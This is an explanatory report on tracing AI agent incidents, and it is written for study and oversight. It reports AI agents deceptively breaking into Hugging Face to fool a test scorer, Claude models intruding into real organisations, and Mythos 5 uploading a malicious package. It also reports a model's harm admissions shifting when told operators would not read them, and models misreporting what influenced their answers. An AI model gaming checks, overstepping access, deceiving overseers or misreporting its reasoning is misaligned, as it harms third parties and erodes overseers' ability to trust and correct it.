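Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Sol made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

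### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began on 23 July and searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

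Attribution was easy here because Anthropic started with transcripts of its own model and looked for attacks in them, whereas Hugging Face had started with an attack and did not know who was behind it. The difficulty for Anthropic was knowing which transcripts to search.

The first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January, because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR. By then it had had a complete transcript of the attack for about seven months without knowing what was in it.

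Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four known incidents is a limited test of such a search. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also not a random sample, since Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Even with a random sample, finding all four would show only, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. The result makes many further incidents of this kind unlikely, but it can't exclude a few.

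An outsider noticed a fifth case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. They happened during a test that the institute itself was running, and it had deliberately given the model internet access.

### When the fault is not in the model

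In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse, and many suspected that Anthropic had changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) instead attributed the decline to three faults in the software and servers that ran Claude.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two began on 25 August and disrupted how models chose tokens. For example, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

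Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different servers, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

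This case matters for text as well as actions. A wrongly chosen token can mislead a probability-based detector just as an edit can, so the detector might reject text that came from the developer's service. To avoid this, the developer needs a record of the software running at the time as well as a copy of the model.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the developer understood what had happened | What settled it |
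|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | 9 days from the first command on its servers | Credentials, a server name and a storage account that appeared in both companies' investigations |
| Three Claude incidents | Anthropic, in a review | Up to nearly 4 months | Transcripts of its own tests |
| Fourth Claude incident | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About 7 months | A transcript that the first search had missed |
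| Faults in running Claude | Users | More than 5 weeks | Tracing users' reports to changes in the serving software |

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI and the outside researchers agree on which models attacked Hugging Face, but give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

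The researchers' version fits the agents' recorded reasoning better. Many agents were already sure that their task was impossible. They also had a way to work out the secret code they were supposed to capture, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked another company to get round that check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as the researchers could tell.

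Other evidence, which doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their aims, strongly suggests that impossible tasks helped to drive them to the message board. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

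Anthropic became more cautious about relying on a model's stated reasons. In July, it said that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had believed that its targets were part of a simulation. The test instructions had wrongly said that Claude had no internet access, and Claude often described the internet as simulated in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue with the task.

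### Rerunning the model

A developer can test an explanation of its model's behaviour by going back to a point in the transcript, changing something and letting the model continue. If the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, adding evidence that the target was real should stop the attack.

Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. The researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. A belief that the target was fake therefore can't have been the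 main cause of those actions.

One line stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

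The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly recognised such evidence. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

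Reruns can also show whether a single event was typical. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that an internal research model stopped its attack after realising its target was a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. About half the runs would still be going after 120 actions if each further ten actions gave the model the same independent chance to stop, but many might never stop if the same run tends to make the same choice each time.

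Being able to rerun the model is one of a developer's clearest advantages over an outsider who has only the transcript. The developer can lose this advantage. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which was a sensible precaution but meant that Wijk and colleagues could not question the model or replay its decisions.

Access to activations added less. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the translated activations indicated something real. The translations can contain invented content, however, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

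### Can the model explain itself?

Asking the model takes much less compute than rerunning it thousands of times. The question is whether a model can accurately report anything about its own behaviour that an observer couldn't work out from the same transcript.

*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) provided some early evidence that a model may have information about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from records of it. The researchers trained one model to predict its own responses to prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's responses, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When the researchers changed its behaviour through further training, its predictions tended to follow the change.

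We would expect that result if the model had some private access to its own tendencies. But the method worked on simple tasks and failed on more complex ones. Predicting one short choice is also much easier than explaining an attack made up of hundreds of actions.

Two papers from 2025 challenged the idea of private access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models questions about grammar and word choice, and compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the sentences in question. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves, as Binder and colleagues had, so both results can be right. Song and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer questioning an ordinary model,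 which has not had that training.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argued for a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model's report about itself counts only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could find out with no more computation. They asked models whether their temperature setting was high or low. The writing style requested in the prompt influenced the answers, which suggests that the models were guessing from the text, as any reader could.

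*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which found that some Claude models can recognise prefilled words, sets similar conditions. A model's report must be accurate, must change if the internal state changes, and must not come from reading its own output. To test this, the researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best test conditions. The paper concludes that some introspection is possible, but that models still usually fail.

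A model that explains an incident after the fact usually fails the last of these conditions, because its transcript is in its context. Its answers can also depend on who it is told will read them. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5 and asked it whether its actions might cause real harm, it said they might in 13% of cases. That rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted a chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

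### Did the user's suggestion change the answer?

Even a much simpler question about causes is hard to answer for current models. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is Canberra, but I'm not sure", and the model answers "Canberra". The user's suggestion may have caused that answer, or the model might have given the same answer without it.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell when a suggested answer has influenced their own. After answering a question that included a suggestion, the model had to state what information it had relied on. The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as an influence if the model had followed it at first but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as having no influence if the model had not followed it at first,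 or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the repeats. They excluded cases where the model had followed the suggestion and then gave the same answer in exactly two repeats.

Four attempts give only a rough measure of a suggestion's influence. A model that would give the suggested answer half the time anyway has a 31% chance of giving it at most once in four attempts, and the same chance of giving it at least three times. But most models' statements were so far from the measured influence that this uncertainty can hardly explain the results.

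The main measure was balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{credits it} \mid \text{influence}) + P(\text{does not credit it} \mid \text{no influence})\Big)$$

A model that always credits the user scores 0.50, and so does one that never does. The eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them mentioned the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The other two mentioned it more often, but also when it had made no difference:

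| Model | Credited the suggestion when it had an influence | Credited it when it had none | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Zhou and colleagues took a model's own answers, corrected only the final statement about what the model had relied on, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers. This training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. Three other open models scored between 0.85 and 0.90 after training.

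A model could score well on this test by reporting that the user's suggestion influenced its answer whenever the two match, since models seldom give the suggested wrong answer otherwise. But the trained models also did better than chance among only the answers that matched the suggestion, where this strategy doesn't help, so they had learned something about when they depend on a suggestion.

The skill was fairly narrow. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on four kinds of information, including search results and other models' answers, improved on all four and partly on kinds it had not seen. Training only on users' suggestions made the model's statements about other kinds of information less accurate. When trained to admit the influence in its reasoning, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 there, but stayed at 0.50 in its final statement. A developer that reads the reasoning could therefore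 learn about influences that the model doesn't disclose to the user.

The researchers do not claim that the trained models look inside themselves. The models may only have learned which questions they tend to get right without help. A developer can accept a useful report without knowing how the model produced it, but should check the report the way the researchers produced the correct labels, by removing the information and running the model again.

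### Signed requests from agents

All these methods help the developer after the event, but the operator of a website that receives a request from an AI agent wants to know immediately who sent it. Websites have traditionally relied on the name a program gives, which anyone can copy, or on its internet address, which can change or be shared by many users.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature typically also covers the website's name and an expiry time. The website can check the signature with the public key, but can't use that key to create one. OpenAI adopted this method for ChatGPT's agent in 2025, using an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, began recognising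 signed agents the same year.

A valid signature shows that a request came through a service that holds the key. Unlike a detector's score, it doesn't rely on guessing from style, and it works equally well for a one-word request. It doesn't show whether the agent was following its user's instructions, or which model was used, since one service may run several. A signature that covers only the website's name and the time also doesn't prove what the agent asked the site to do. The website needs its own log for that, and the developer needs its own records to connect the request to a user and a run.

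Signatures would probably not have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. The agents ran in a research environment, not in the ChatGPT product that signs its requests, and much of their traffic passed through other companies' services. A customer who connects a model to their own browsing software, or runs an open-weight model, can also send requests without the developer's signature. A website can use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but an unsigned request could come from a person, an ordinary program or any company's model.
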